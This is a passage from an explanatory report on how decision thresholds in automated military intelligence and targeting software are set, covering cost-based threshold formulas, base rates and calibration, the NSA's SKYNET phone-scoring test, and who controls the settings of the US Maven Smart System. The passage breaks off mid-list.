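# Decision Thresholds in Automated Military Intelligence: How They Are Set, Inherited, Reviewed and Challenged

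## Scores, thresholds and weights in military intelligence

Armed forces collect far more images, radar tracks and intercepted messages than their analysts can look at. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2022 estimate by the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its imagery. Software therefore does much of the first sorting. It gives each person, object or signal a *score*, a number for how well the item fits a category such as "rocket launcher" or "member of an armed group". It then compares the score with a *decision threshold*, the value at which the software or its users do something different, such as drawing a box on a screen, adding a name to a list or calling an analyst over. Analysts mostly do not see items that score below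 the threshold.

Air-defence crews have had computer aids for decades, since long before the current wave of AI. The older aids follow rules that people wrote, so the same input always gives the same output. Newer ones learn patterns from large volumes of data, as *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) explains. Both kinds are *decision-support systems*, which sort, rank or recommend but leave the formal decision to a person. *Digital Targeting* (King, 2024) argues that armed forces have so far used AI mainly to process data for intelligence and targeting, although public debate has focused on weapons that pick their own targets. If that is right, much of AI's influence in war comes through settings that take effect well before anyone fires.

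### A thousand vehicles

In this invented example, 1,000 vehicles use a road near a front line in one day, and 20 of them are rocket launchers disguised as ordinary trucks. The *base rate*, the share of cases examined that truly belong to the category, is therefore 2%. A vision model processes drone video of the road and gives every vehicle a score between 0 and 1. A *false positive* is an ordinary vehicle that the software flags as a launcher, and a *miss* is a launcher that it fails to flag. *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct.

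| Threshold | Vehicles flagged | Launchers found | False positives | Misses | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 133 | 19 | 114 | 1 | 14% |
| 0.80 | 64 | 16 | 48 | 4 | 25% |
| 0.90 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50% |

At 0.80 the model sorts 948 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly, which a sales brochure could truthfully call 95% accuracy. Three out of four flags are still wrong. Ordinary vehicles outnumber launchers 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them swamps the real finds. (A program that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate on this road.)

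The scores also look like probabilities, but here they are not. Scores have good *calibration* if they match actual frequencies, so about 85% of the vehicles that score around 0.85 should be launchers. On this road, 44 vehicles score between 0.80 and 0.90, but only six of them are launchers. Such a gap can arise without any fault in the model. If the developers tested it on images in which half the vehicles were launchers, almost nine in ten vehicles in the same score band would have been launchers. The model performs no worse on the road than in the test, but launchers make up a much smaller share of the vehicles there.

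Even a well-tested threshold can stop performing as it did in testing, though its value has not changed. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed and had the developers improve it. If nobody had noticed, the setting would have looked the same on the screen but produced different errors.

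With the model fixed, the owner of the threshold can only move to another row of the table, which reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removes 38 false positives but adds six missed launchers. Lowering it to 0.60 instead finds three more launchers but wrongly flags 66 more ordinary vehicles. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires a better sensor, a better model or more evidence.

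So somebody has to decide how many wrongly flagged vehicles are as bad as one missed launcher, and testing the model cannot settle this. A formula can turn that judgement into a threshold, but it needs the judgement as an input. The answer depends partly on what a flag leads to. A threshold of 0.60 may be fine if an analyst then spends two minutes on a video clip, but 0.90 is alarming if a flag leads more or less directly to a missile strike. The answer also depends on how much weight each group's safety is given, since drivers on the road bear most of the false positives, while people within range of the rockets bear the misses.

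Quite possibly nobody makes this decision. Software comes with a *default*, the value it uses until somebody changes it. If the vision model's default is 0.60, it produces 133 flags a day on the road until someone with the authority to change the setting questions it.

### The path of one vehicle

There are many such settings between a sensor and a strike. The Ukrainian defence ministry's *What is the kill chain* defines the "kill chain" as the whole sequence from detecting a target to assessing the result. *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* (Bodenmüller, 2018), written at Airbus Defence and Space, gives a fairly detailed public account of NATO's standard method for the middle of that sequence, where separate pieces of evidence become a label. The path below follows a single truck from the invented road. It combines Bodenmüller's account with published descriptions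 of American practice, so it does not represent the procedure of any one army.

1. A radar built to find moving targets ignores whatever moves more slowly than a set speed, since the ground and everything standing on it would otherwise fill the display. If the truck crawls, it may never appear.
2. The truck does appear, and a drone films it. The vision model gives it 0.84. The threshold is 0.80, so a box appears around it on a screen.
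3. An antenna picks up a radio signal from roughly the same place. Did this truck send it? Bodenmüller describes the matching of reports to objects as a hard yes or no, which the software may reach by averaging several attempts. A wrong yes pins another vehicle's evidence on this one.
4. The software now needs a *weight* for each piece of evidence, that is, how much it counts towards the score. In the NATO method weights come from tables of likelihoods: how often a source makes a given report about a launcher, and how often about anything else. For a flag from the vision model those figures are 80% and about 5%. Say the radio signal is ten times as common among launchers as among other vehicles. The software multiplies the likelihoods and combines them with a "force mix ratio", an advance estimate of how common each kind of object is in the area. If that estimate is 2% launchers, the truck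 comes out at 77%. If it is 3%, the truck comes out at 83%.
5. Then the truck gets a label, from a scale that includes "friend", "neutral", "suspect" and "hostile". A simple threshold on the probability would do, and with the line at 80% the choice between 2% and 3% in the previous step settles the matter. More usually, Bodenmüller writes, the software consults a table of losses, which puts a price on each possible wrong label, and proposes the label with the lowest expected loss. Users supply different tables for peace and for times of tension. The same truck could therefore go from "suspect" to "hostile" without any new fact about the truck.
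6. Analysts nominate it as a target. In American air planning, nominations go onto a joint list in order of priority, and planners then match targets to weapons, aircraft and crews in a cycle that takes 72 hours, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, describe. There are only so many aircraft. A place on the list thus works like a threshold, though one that shifts with the supply of aircraft and that nobody wrote down as a number.
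7. A commander approves or refuses. The Cove, a professional forum of the Australian Army, sketches this moment in an illustrative scene: a recommendation from a partner country's model, "Confidence point nine four", and ninety seconds to authorise. On the invented road, half the vehicles that score above 0.90 are ordinary trucks. Whether 0.94 means something better in the commander's case depends on tests that the commander has probably never seen.

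The weights in step 4 deserve as much scrutiny as the thresholds. A one-point change in an estimate made before the truck set out pushed the truck's score over an unchanged threshold. Multiplying likelihoods also assumes that the sources err independently. If one faulty position fix links both the radio intercept and the drone video to the wrong truck, the software counts one mistake as two pieces of evidence. *STANAG 4162* (2009), NATO's standard on the subject, since replaced by a newer edition, has a chapter on dependencies, so the problem was already known in 2009.

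Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes the point more broadly in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*. She describes targeting software as a series of algorithms, each with flaws that feed into the others. Misses certainly accumulate across stages. If four stages each pass 95% of the launchers that reach them, only 81% get through all four. The effect on false positives depends on whether a later stage uses new evidence or merely accepts the earlier label.

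### Kinds of threshold

People use the word "threshold" for settings that work quite differently. A sensor filter, like the minimum speed in step 1, acts on a physical quantity before the system calculates any score. Analysts further along cannot correct its errors because they never see what it discarded.

A classification criterion is a rule for what counts as a member of a category, and it need not involve a score either. Bodenmüller's software, for example, classifies ships as friendly, neutral or hostile. Ships broadcast an identity number, three digits of which stand for the country of registration, and the software looks that country up in a table of allegiances. This method has no threshold to adjust, but the table must be correct. Bodenmüller also warns that the broadcasts are easy to fake.

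Cut-offs on a person's score use similar arithmetic to the vehicle example, but the category is much less clear. Whether a truck carries rockets is a factual question, while "member of an armed group" might cover a fighter, a cook or a cousin who lends out his phone. Two careful analysts could agree on every fact about a man and still disagree on whether flagging him was a false positive, which makes any published error rate hard to interpret. Nadibaidze and colleagues review a reported case of this kind of scoring, the Israeli system Lavender.

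A limit on the age of data applies regardless of a target's score. After a US strike hit a girls' school in Iran in 2026, the Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once been part of a neighbouring military base, and that a fence had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016 (Defense One, 2026). A rule that requires new imagery for every target record older than a set age would catch this sort of error.

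Triggers for human review determine who looks at an item, without deciding what the item is. Bodenmüller's software compares what different sources imply about the same object and warns the operator when they diverge by more than a set amount. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), the American data company Palantir claims that its MetaConstellation platform alerts operators whenever rules they have set are satisfied. A trigger that is too sensitive gives operators more warnings than they can handle, while one that isn't sensitive enough misses real conflicts.

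Policy standards are separate from all of these. American rules for strikes outside war zones have at times required "near certainty" that the target is present and that no civilian will be harmed. A person has to judge that from all the evidence, including evidence the software never had, and the standard does not correspond to 0.90 or 0.99 on a model's scale. Limits on expected civilian deaths are different again, because they concern the consequences of a strike. Even if the truck is certainly a launcher, it may be parked next to a clinic.

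### The Maven Smart System

The US military's Maven Smart System puts many of these steps on one screen. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 and also supplies its target-recognition models. Palantir builds the platform and the government owns it. The system gathers intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). In 2024, the version at the US command for the Middle East drew on 179 data sources, according to CSIS. Vision models find possible targets and mark them with yellow boxes. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones (Tom's Hardware, *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*). Analysts check the labels. A recommendation algorithm then ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike. The user can compare them by time, distance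 and fuel, order the strike and watch the result in the same interface. Language models answer questions in plain English and look for patterns across thousands of earlier detections. The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

At high volume, a small change in a setting affects many cases. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Maven had more than 100,000 users by September 2026, and that officials credit it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day. This count of strikes does not show how many flags were wrong. Some output may now reach commanders without passing through an analyst. Tom's Hardware reports that in March 2026 the director of the agency that then oversaw Maven said the agency would begin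 sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June. For anything sent that way, the software's settings are the last check before it reaches the commander.

Even a correct detection can mislead. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven's vision software detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men. The survivor, who lost an arm, said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press; the US military rejected his claim of harm. If he told the truth, a tally of the software's errors would still count this detection as a success, because the software was looking for vehicles and found one, whether or not it was a threat.

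### How little is public

Public sources describe in some detail how these systems work but almost never give the values they use. Bodenmüller's published tables have letters in place of values, with A, B and C for the reliability of a ship's broadcast and a grid of Ls for the losses. CSIS's explainer gives neither the confidence at which a yellow box appears nor the share of boxes that turn out to be wrong. Probasco, who interviewed Maven's developers and watched an exercise, considers it inappropriate to publish details of a system in operational use. Nadibaidze and colleagues add that outsiders without privileged access can hardly establish what part such a system played in a particular strike.

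There are good military reasons for some of this secrecy. An enemy who knew the minimum speed of a radar filter would drive just below it. But the secrecy also covers error rates, review dates and the names of the people who chose the values, which are much less obviously useful to an enemy. The settings that did become public mostly came out through leaks, anonymous interviews and accident inquiries. They are a skewed sample, because people seldom have a reason to leak or investigate settings that worked well.

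## How to choose a threshold: errors, costs and base rates

The standard method for choosing a threshold has been public for decades. Most of the literature comes from medicine, banking and fraud detection, where people can often find out afterwards which decisions were wrong.

### The cost rule

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) starts from the principle that one should choose the action with the lowest expected cost. Suppose a vehicle on the invented road has probability p of being a launcher. C_FP is the cost of a false positive, C_FN is the cost of a miss (a false negative), and we assume correct decisions have no cost.

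- Flagging the vehicle is a mistake only if it is an ordinary truck, so flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP.
- Leaving it alone is a mistake only if it is a launcher, so that has an expected cost of p × C_FN.
- Flagging is at least as good when (1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN, which rearranges to **p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)**.

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a false positive counts 19 times as much as a miss, the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95. If a miss counts four times as much as a false positive, the threshold is 0.2, and the software should flag some vehicles that are probably harmless. In Elkan's civilian example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

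Only the ratio of the two costs affects the threshold. Multiplying both by a thousand changes nothing, so whoever sets the threshold doesn't have to put a dollar value on a life, but does have to decide how many errors of one kind are as bad as one of the other. In scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, the default threshold is a probability of 0.5. The library's guide, *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, calls this default "most likely not optimal for the task at hand". A programmer who keeps it still treats both errors as equally bad, probably without thinking about it.

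*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains why it is often safe to assume that correct decisions do no harm, because what usually matters is how much worse the error is than the right decision. In targeting, though, a correct flag can also do harm. Suppose a false positive does 4 units of harm and a miss does 1, which gives a threshold of 0.80. If a strike on a real launcher does 0.5 units of harm to people nearby, a miss is only 0.5 units worse than a hit, and the threshold rises to 4/4.5, or about 0.89.

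It is also easy to err in the other direction by measuring the costs of different outcomes from different baselines. Elkan shows that this makes the costs supplied with a well-known German credit dataset contradict each other. A planner could make the same mistake by entering each missed launcher as a loss of 1 and each destroyed launcher as a gain of 1. That counts the same rockets twice and lowers the threshold from 0.80 to 0.67.

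The harm an error does also varies from case to case. In Elkan's card example, a bank that approves a fraudulent payment loses the amount of the payment. A truck alone in a field and a truck in a crowded market also need different thresholds, so a single threshold for the whole road can at best be right on average.

### When the score is not a probability

The formula needs calibrated scores. *ERP-RiskBench* (2026), a paper on detecting financial risk, gives the same warning when it applies this rule. The scores on the invented road are far from calibrated, since only 14% of the vehicles scored between 0.80 and 0.90 are launchers. Setting this software to a threshold of 0.95 calculated with the formula would therefore produce quite different results from those the formula is meant to give.

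One remedy is to recalibrate the scores. Another is to skip the formula, run the model on cases like those on the real road, count the errors at each threshold and add them up, weighted by seriousness. The table does this for the road, always giving the less serious error a weight of 1.

| Threshold | False positives | Misses | Total cost if a false positive counts 19 times a miss | Total cost if a miss counts 20 times a false positive | Total cost if a miss counts 50 times a false positive |
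|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 114 | 1 | 2,167 | **134** | **164** |
| 0.80 | 48 | 4 | 916 | **128** | 248 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 10 | 200 | 210 | 510 |
| Flag nothing | 0 | 20 | **20** | 400 | 1,000 |

If a flag only sends an analyst to a video clip, a miss might well count 20 times as much as a false positive, and a threshold of 0.80 does slightly better than 0.60. If a miss counts 50 times as much, 0.60 is clearly better. If a flag leads more or less directly to a strike and a false positive counts 19 times as much as a miss, flagging nothing gives the lowest weighted error total in the table, by a factor of ten. The model isn't good enough for that use at any of the three thresholds.

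With raw scores, the base rate enters the calculation alongside the costs. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026), written about blood tests, multiplies the cost of each error by the share of the population that can suffer it. The best cut-off then depends on a *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more common a score is among launchers than among other vehicles. Ordinary vehicles outnumber launchers 49 to 1, so with equal costs a score has to be 49 times as common among launchers before it justifies a flag. If a false positive counts 19 times as much, the figure is 931. A threshold on a raw score thus contains an estimate of the base rate, and goes out of date with it. Calibrated scores make the correction easier, since, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out, the owner then knows how to move the threshold when the base rate or the costs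 change. (Adding a third option, such as the manual review in *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025), can produce two thresholds with a band for human checking between them.)

### Two methods that leave the costs unstated

Many organisations would rather not write down a cost ratio, and two common methods let them choose a threshold without one. If higher scores mean stronger evidence, these methods and the cost rule all select cases from the top of the same ranked list, but they set the cutoff at different points.

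The Neyman–Pearson method sets a maximum false-positive rate and then minimises misses within that limit. The false-positive rate is the share of *ordinary* vehicles that the software flags. In the road example, a limit of 5% allows 49 false positives among 980 ordinary vehicles. The lowest threshold in the table that meets this limit is 0.80, which produces 48. A commander can promise such a limit, and testers can check it if they have a large sample of vehicles that are known to be harmless and that resemble the traffic on the real road.

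But a low false-positive rate doesn't mean that most flags are correct. If only two of the 1,000 vehicles were launchers, the same setting would still meet the 5% ceiling, but only about 3% of its flags would be right. Even under a strict ceiling, the number of people wrongly flagged grows with the number scanned. Choosing between a 5% and a 1% ceiling also means weighing the extra false positives at 5% against the extra misses at 1%, which is the cost judgement that the method seemed to avoid.

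A capacity rule selects as many of the highest-scoring cases as people can handle. If analysts can check 20 vehicles a day, they get the top 20. An advantage of this rule is that it needs only a decent ranking, not calibrated probabilities. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers, which treat pieces of evidence as independent, tend to rank cases correctly even though their probabilities are usually too extreme.

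The rule will also flag 20 vehicles on a day when no launchers are on the road, and on a day with 60 launchers it will miss at least 40. If the unit hires more analysts and can check 64 vehicles, the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.80 and precision halves, although nobody decided to accept weaker evidence. That may be harmless if handling a flagged vehicle means watching a clip, but if it means striking the vehicle, the number of missiles available determines how strong the evidence has to be.

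### SKYNET

The fullest public set of numbers for a system that scores people comes from SKYNET, a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme that searched Pakistani phone records for al-Qaeda couriers. NSA analysts described a test of it in *SKYNET* (2012), a top-secret slide deck that the news site The Intercept published in May 2015. They used versions of both methods above, fixing one error rate and reporting the other, and counting known suspects among the top 100 and top 500 scores. They did not state in the deck how serious either error would be.

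The test ran as follows:

1. The analysts had seven phone identities that they attributed to known couriers. Each consisted of a phone number and the subscriber number on a SIM card. They called such identifiers "selectors".
2. They described each phone by 80 features of its metadata, including where it travelled and how many calls it received.
3. They set aside one courier phone, trained a model to tell the other six from ordinary Pakistani phones, and checked how highly the missing one scored. They repeated this for all seven.
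4. For comparison they used 100,000 randomly chosen selectors and assumed that none of these belonged to a courier.
5. They placed the threshold where the model missed half the couriers and read off the share of ordinary phones above it, which they called the false alarm rate.

The analysts' first detector measured how close a phone was to the average courier, and its better version had a false alarm rate of 20%. A *random forest*, a model that combines many decision trees, reduced this to 0.18%. The analysts concluded that they could find couriers "at very low false alarm rates, if we're allowed to miss half of them".

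In the test sample, 0.18% is 180 phones. But the analysts were scanning about 55 million selectors, and 0.18% of those is about 99,000 false positives. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* gives the same figure. The number of real couriers is unknown, but if there were 1,000, the system would flag 500 of them along with about 99,000 other phones. Its precision would be about 0.5%, meaning that roughly 199 of every 200 flags would be wrong.

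The analysts then added training examples. They searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", took the mobile numbers they found there and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. With these additions they reported a false alarm rate of 0.008%, again at a 50% miss rate. That corresponds to about 4,400 false positives among 55 million selectors, a very large improvement. How good it is in practice depends on a number that nobody outside the agency knows, and perhaps nobody inside it either:

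| Assumed couriers among 55 million | Couriers found | Precision at 0.18% | Precision at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4.8% | 53% |

The 0.008% is also less reliable than it looks. It amounts to eight phones in a sample of 100,000, and chance alone could easily have made that four or fifteen. Scaled up, that range gives about 2,000 to 9,000 false positives. The extra data slightly worsened another measure in the same results table, the *mean reciprocal rank*, which fell from 1/9.9 to 1/14. This measure is the average of one divided by each hidden courier's place in the ranking.

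The NSA's assessment may have a more basic flaw. Popular Science reports that Patrick Ball, who heads research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, argued to Ars Technica that the assessment would be worthless if the NSA had used the same records for training and testing. The analysts held each courier out of training in turn, but they mention no such step for the 100,000 ordinary phones. A model trained to treat those phones as harmless would raise fewer false alarms among them than among phones it hadn't seen. The slides don't show whether the ordinary phones used for testing were also used for training.

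### What seven couriers can prove

Seven examples can show that the model detected a real difference between some couriers' phones and most other phones. If scores were random, the chance that at least three of the seven couriers' phones would land in the top 0.18% is about one in five million.

Seven examples are too few to estimate reliably how many couriers the system would miss. The 50% figure is itself an approximation, since half of seven isn't a whole number. If the threshold caught four of the seven, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of all similar couriers it would catch runs from 18% to 90%. This uncertainty hardly affects the pessimistic conclusion about precision, because even if the system caught all of the assumed 1,000 couriers, 99,000 false positives would keep precision at 1%.

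The interval also assumes that the seven are independent and typical examples, which is doubtful. They are phone identities, and one person may use several. If two belonged to the same man, setting one aside for testing left his other phone in the training data, which would make the test easier than the real search. The seven also belonged to couriers the agency had already found, and couriers who had escaped notice may well have behaved differently. Ball told SC Magazine that random forests are a good method but called the training data insufficient and unrepresentative.

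Of the top 500 selectors, 21 were already "tasked" (marked by the agency for collection), when chance would have produced fewer than one. This supports the ranking, but a tasked phone does not necessarily belong to a courier. The extra training examples came from intelligence reports, so some of them may also have been tasked phones. If the analysts left these in the ranking, part of the success came from testing the model on its own training data.

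One of the findings they presented shows how hard it is to tell couriers from other people who move like them. Of the phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the highest-scoring one probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, a longtime Al Jazeera journalist. The slide notes his employer but also lists him as a member of al-Qaeda, and he denies any association with it. His work included interviewing Osama bin Laden and required frequent contact with people close to militants. If his account is true, the model correctly found a phone that moved like a courier's, but the label on the slide was wrong.

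### An experiment or a strike list?

The slides report an experiment, which is a good reply to critics who have used the 99,000 figure as if the NSA had put that many people in danger. The analysts called their results preliminary and wrote that much remained to be done. The 50% miss rate was a convenient point for comparing models, and nothing in the slides shows that anyone used it as an operating threshold. When the analysts examined real results, they looked at the top few hundred scores.

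A second deck that The Intercept published the same day supports this reading. It describes SKYNET as a collaborative research effort and lists the courier models as one tool among several. Other tools searched for phones that only received calls, changed SIM cards unusually often or were frequently switched off. A "human in the loop" was to evaluate the resulting travel reports and decide which to prioritize. Jim Treinen, an executive at the security company ProtectWise, likewise told SC Magazine that the algorithm was more likely to be advisory and that he expected, or at least hoped, that human analysts made the final decisions.

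Zaidan sued the US government, arguing that SKYNET had put him on a list of people the government intended to kill. In 2018 the US District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed his claim for lack of standing in *Zaidan v. Trump*. The judge accepted for the sake of argument that he was on a SKYNET list, but found it speculative that this had put him on a "Kill List", because he had not alleged that anyone on the SKYNET list had been the target of a strike. The court ruled on his pleadings, before any evidence came out, so the decision doesn't establish that the two lists were unconnected.

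The reply refutes the claim that SKYNET marked 99,000 people for death, but it doesn't show that a false-positive rate of 0.18% was good. Running the system over the whole population at that threshold would have produced tens of thousands of wrong names, whatever the names were for. The slides also don't show what the agency did after 2012.

### Weights and double counting

The weight of a piece of evidence is easiest to handle as a likelihood ratio. Say that 1% of the people in some group are couriers, which makes the odds 1 to 99. A report has a strength of 10 if it is ten times as likely to turn up about a courier as about anyone else. To update the odds, multiply them by the strength of the report:

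- One report gives 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%.
- A second independent report of the same strength gives 100 to 99, or about 50%.

Suppose that the second report is a copy of the first. An informant tells one agency that a man carries messages, a partner agency summarises the claim, and both documents reach the database. The evidence still supports a probability of only 9%, but software that treats the reports as independent will show 50%. With four copies of the same claim it shows 99%, which exceeds the strict threshold of 0.95 and would also exceed one of 0.98.

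Two pieces of evidence can be dependent even if they come from different sources. A journalist who covers militants travels to where they live and talks to them on the phone. Each fact alone makes him look more like a courier, but his job explains both, so once his travel has been counted, the phone calls add much less evidence than they seem to. Software that multiplies the two weights in effect counts his profession twice. The slides don't show how the model arrived at Zaidan's score, so it is unknown whether this happened to him.

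For classifiers with overconfident probabilities, Elkan advises finding by experiment the cut-off on the model's scale that corresponds to the desired true probability. This works when the exaggeration is similar across cases. It works less well for copied reports, because some people's files contain many copies and others contain none. Two men may both score 50%, one based on two separate observations and the other on one rumour recorded twice. No cut-off can separate them, and a capacity rule will rank them equally. Someone has to record where each report came from before the software combines the reports.

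### Can the cost of a wrongly targeted person go into a ratio?

Many people will object that the cost rule is wrong in principle. They might argue that no number of missed launchers is equal to an innocent man's death, and that writing down 19 or 50 makes a moral question look like arithmetic.

The usual reply is that every threshold implies a ratio, whether or not anyone writes it down. On a calibrated scale, 0.95 implies that a false positive is 19 times as bad as a miss, and 0.99 implies 99 times. Elkan's formula can be used to work back from a threshold to a ratio because the decision depends only on how bad the two errors are relative to each other. With uncalibrated scores, the ratio still exists but is harder to see. In the invented road example, moving from 0.80 to 0.90 would avoid 38 false positives but miss six more launchers, while moving to 0.60 would find three more launchers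 but add 66 false positives. Choosing 0.80 over both alternatives therefore makes sense only if one missed launcher is as bad as roughly 6 to 22 false positives. An officer who took the 0.80 for a true probability would think the reverse, that the setting treated a false positive as four times as bad as a miss, and refusing to discuss the ratio would leave that misunderstanding in place.

This reply seems right, but it has limits. Somebody may hold that no score, however high, justifies putting a person on a strike list. This position gives a false positive infinite cost, which puts the threshold at certainty. It is coherent, and people who hold it need no cost ratio for strike lists, but they can't also support a threshold of 0.99.

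The implied ratio also applies to false flags, not to deaths. If one false flag in 50 got past the analysts and ended in a strike, a ratio of 6 to 22 false flags per missed launcher would imply that one wrongful strike is about as bad as two to eight missed launchers. Whoever sets the flagging threshold may not know how many errors later stages catch, and without that figure they can't tell how their threshold weighs a wrongful strike against a missed launcher.

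The cost rule adds up errors without regard to who suffers them. Ten false positives in one village count the same as ten spread across a country, although the villagers might reasonably consider the concentrated errors worse.

Choosing a threshold doesn't require an exact cost ratio. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) argues that models are meant to estimate outcomes, not to settle how bad they are, and recommends asking people who know the field for plausible bounds on the ratio. If they agree that a false positive is between 10 and 50 times as bad as a miss, the threshold lies between 0.91 and 0.98, and debate can focus on cases that score within that range. The bounds will depend on who is asked. Officers responsible for the people within range of the rockets will probably give lower figures than anyone who speaks for the drivers.

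## Who sets the threshold: vendors, programme offices, analysts and commanders

An engineer at the company that builds the software often chooses a threshold's first value, long before any officer uses the system. The programme office that buys the system, the testers, the unit that configures it, the analyst who works with it and the commander who acts on its output may each get a chance to keep or change that value. None of them has everything needed to choose well, because the people who answer for the strike mostly don't know the error rates, and those who do mostly don't know the mission.

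### The vendor and the programme office

A vendor usually knows its model better than any customer. It can see the test results and, if it has many customers, how the same version performs in different places. It can set every threshold before delivery and may change some later through updates. But it may never learn which flagged trucks turned out to be launchers, because those results are often classified.

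A vendor controls more than it answers for. *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report published by Newsmax, gives Palantir's position that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people choose, approve and answer for the targets. This describes the last step before a strike fairly, but it fits the earlier steps less well. In the example of the invented road, the software draws no box around ten launchers at the default threshold of 0.90, although no person has decided to ignore them.

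One screen may also show output from several vendors' systems. CSIS describes a Palantir example from March 2026 in which Maven took in detections from an outside AI system. A score of 0.84 can correspond to quite different error rates in two models, so applying one cut-off to both would in effect set a different threshold for each.

The programme office is the government team that buys the system and accepts each delivery. It sees the contract and test reports but seldom sees an individual strike. It can demand a different default threshold or refuse the software, and it answers for cost, schedule and performance. If it signs without asking about the defaults, it still adopts them. The legal scholars Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger made this argument about civilian government in *Procurement as Policy* (2019). They wrote that an agency that buys a machine-learning system also takes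 on the policy choices in its design, and that the purchasing process offers little opportunity to debate them.

### Who runs Maven?

Maven shows how hard it can be to identify the responsible office from outside. From 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) produced the vision models, while the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) paid for the licences, according to CSIS. One agency thus supplied the scores and another paid for the screen that displayed them. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a consolidation, and DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) gives the main instructions:

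- NGA hands administration and oversight of the Maven Smart System to a programme office in the CDAO.
- The Pentagon's research and engineering directorate replaces NGA as "authorizing official", the role that formally accepts the risk of running the software on military networks.
- All contracts for the system move to an existing Army agreement with Palantir.
- By the end of September the system becomes a *programme of record*, with its own line in the defence budget.

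Feinberg wrote that the new status would create "clear lines of accountability for performance, oversight, and management".

Oversight of Maven appears to have moved to the CDAO. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) reported in August that Army Colonel Molly Solsbury had taken charge of the system there. In November the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, and Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) lists Maven among the programmes the office supports.

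The rest is unclear. In August a Pentagon official said only that the department was still evaluating "programmatic options". By late November, almost two months after the deadline, there was no clear public confirmation that Maven had become a programme of record or that its contracts had moved to the Army. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that Pentagon spokespeople declined to confirm who the programme director was, and that an unnamed source said Solsbury no longer held the post. Congress and the public may not know whom to call about a setting, though officers who use the system presumably do.

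Feinberg also asked for a plan that considers moving the system again, into a separate office for joint command and control, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about Project Maven, told the outlet she thought nothing would change for NGA's own Maven work, though she meant to check. If she is right, one agency still makes the vision models while another runs the platform, and changing a detection threshold may involve both agencies.

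Emelia Probasco, whose study of the 18th Airborne Corps is discussed above, sees a drawback to clearer ownership. She told DefenseScoop that Maven had lacked formal training because it wasn't a programme of record, but that having very little structure also let it grow so fast. An office that must approve every setting will slow down units that have been fixing problems directly with the developers.

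### Testers and units

Testers can measure how often the software errs under known conditions. They can't normally change a setting, but they can produce an error table like the one for the invented road, and they are responsible for its accuracy. If they test only the default, a unit that changes the setting has no error figures for the new one. They can't test every combination, because a system with five settings that each take four values has 1,024 of them.

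Feinberg promised that the new status would ensure "rigorous testing and evaluation standards". However, Tom's Hardware, citing a report by the Brennan Center for Justice, a New York policy institute, says that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth halved the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office. It adds that his January 2026 AI strategy treats testing requirements as possible "blockers" that a new board can waive. Neither point shows what happened to Maven's own testing.

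The unit that configures the software knows things that no tester can, such as which trucks normally use the road and last week's weather. It can change whatever the vendor has made adjustable, and it answers to its own headquarters for the results. Palantir leaves some important choices to units like this. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes the company's Collateral Concern Check, which searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals, housing and similar places. Users choose the search radius, the data sets to search and the number of checks during the targeting process. The No Strike List, the US military's global list of protected civilian sites, is always included.

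Each choice can hide a building in its own way. Suppose a clinic stands 300 metres from the target:

- A search with a radius of 200 metres does not find it. A radius of 400 metres does, but covers four times the area and will return many more buildings for someone to assess.
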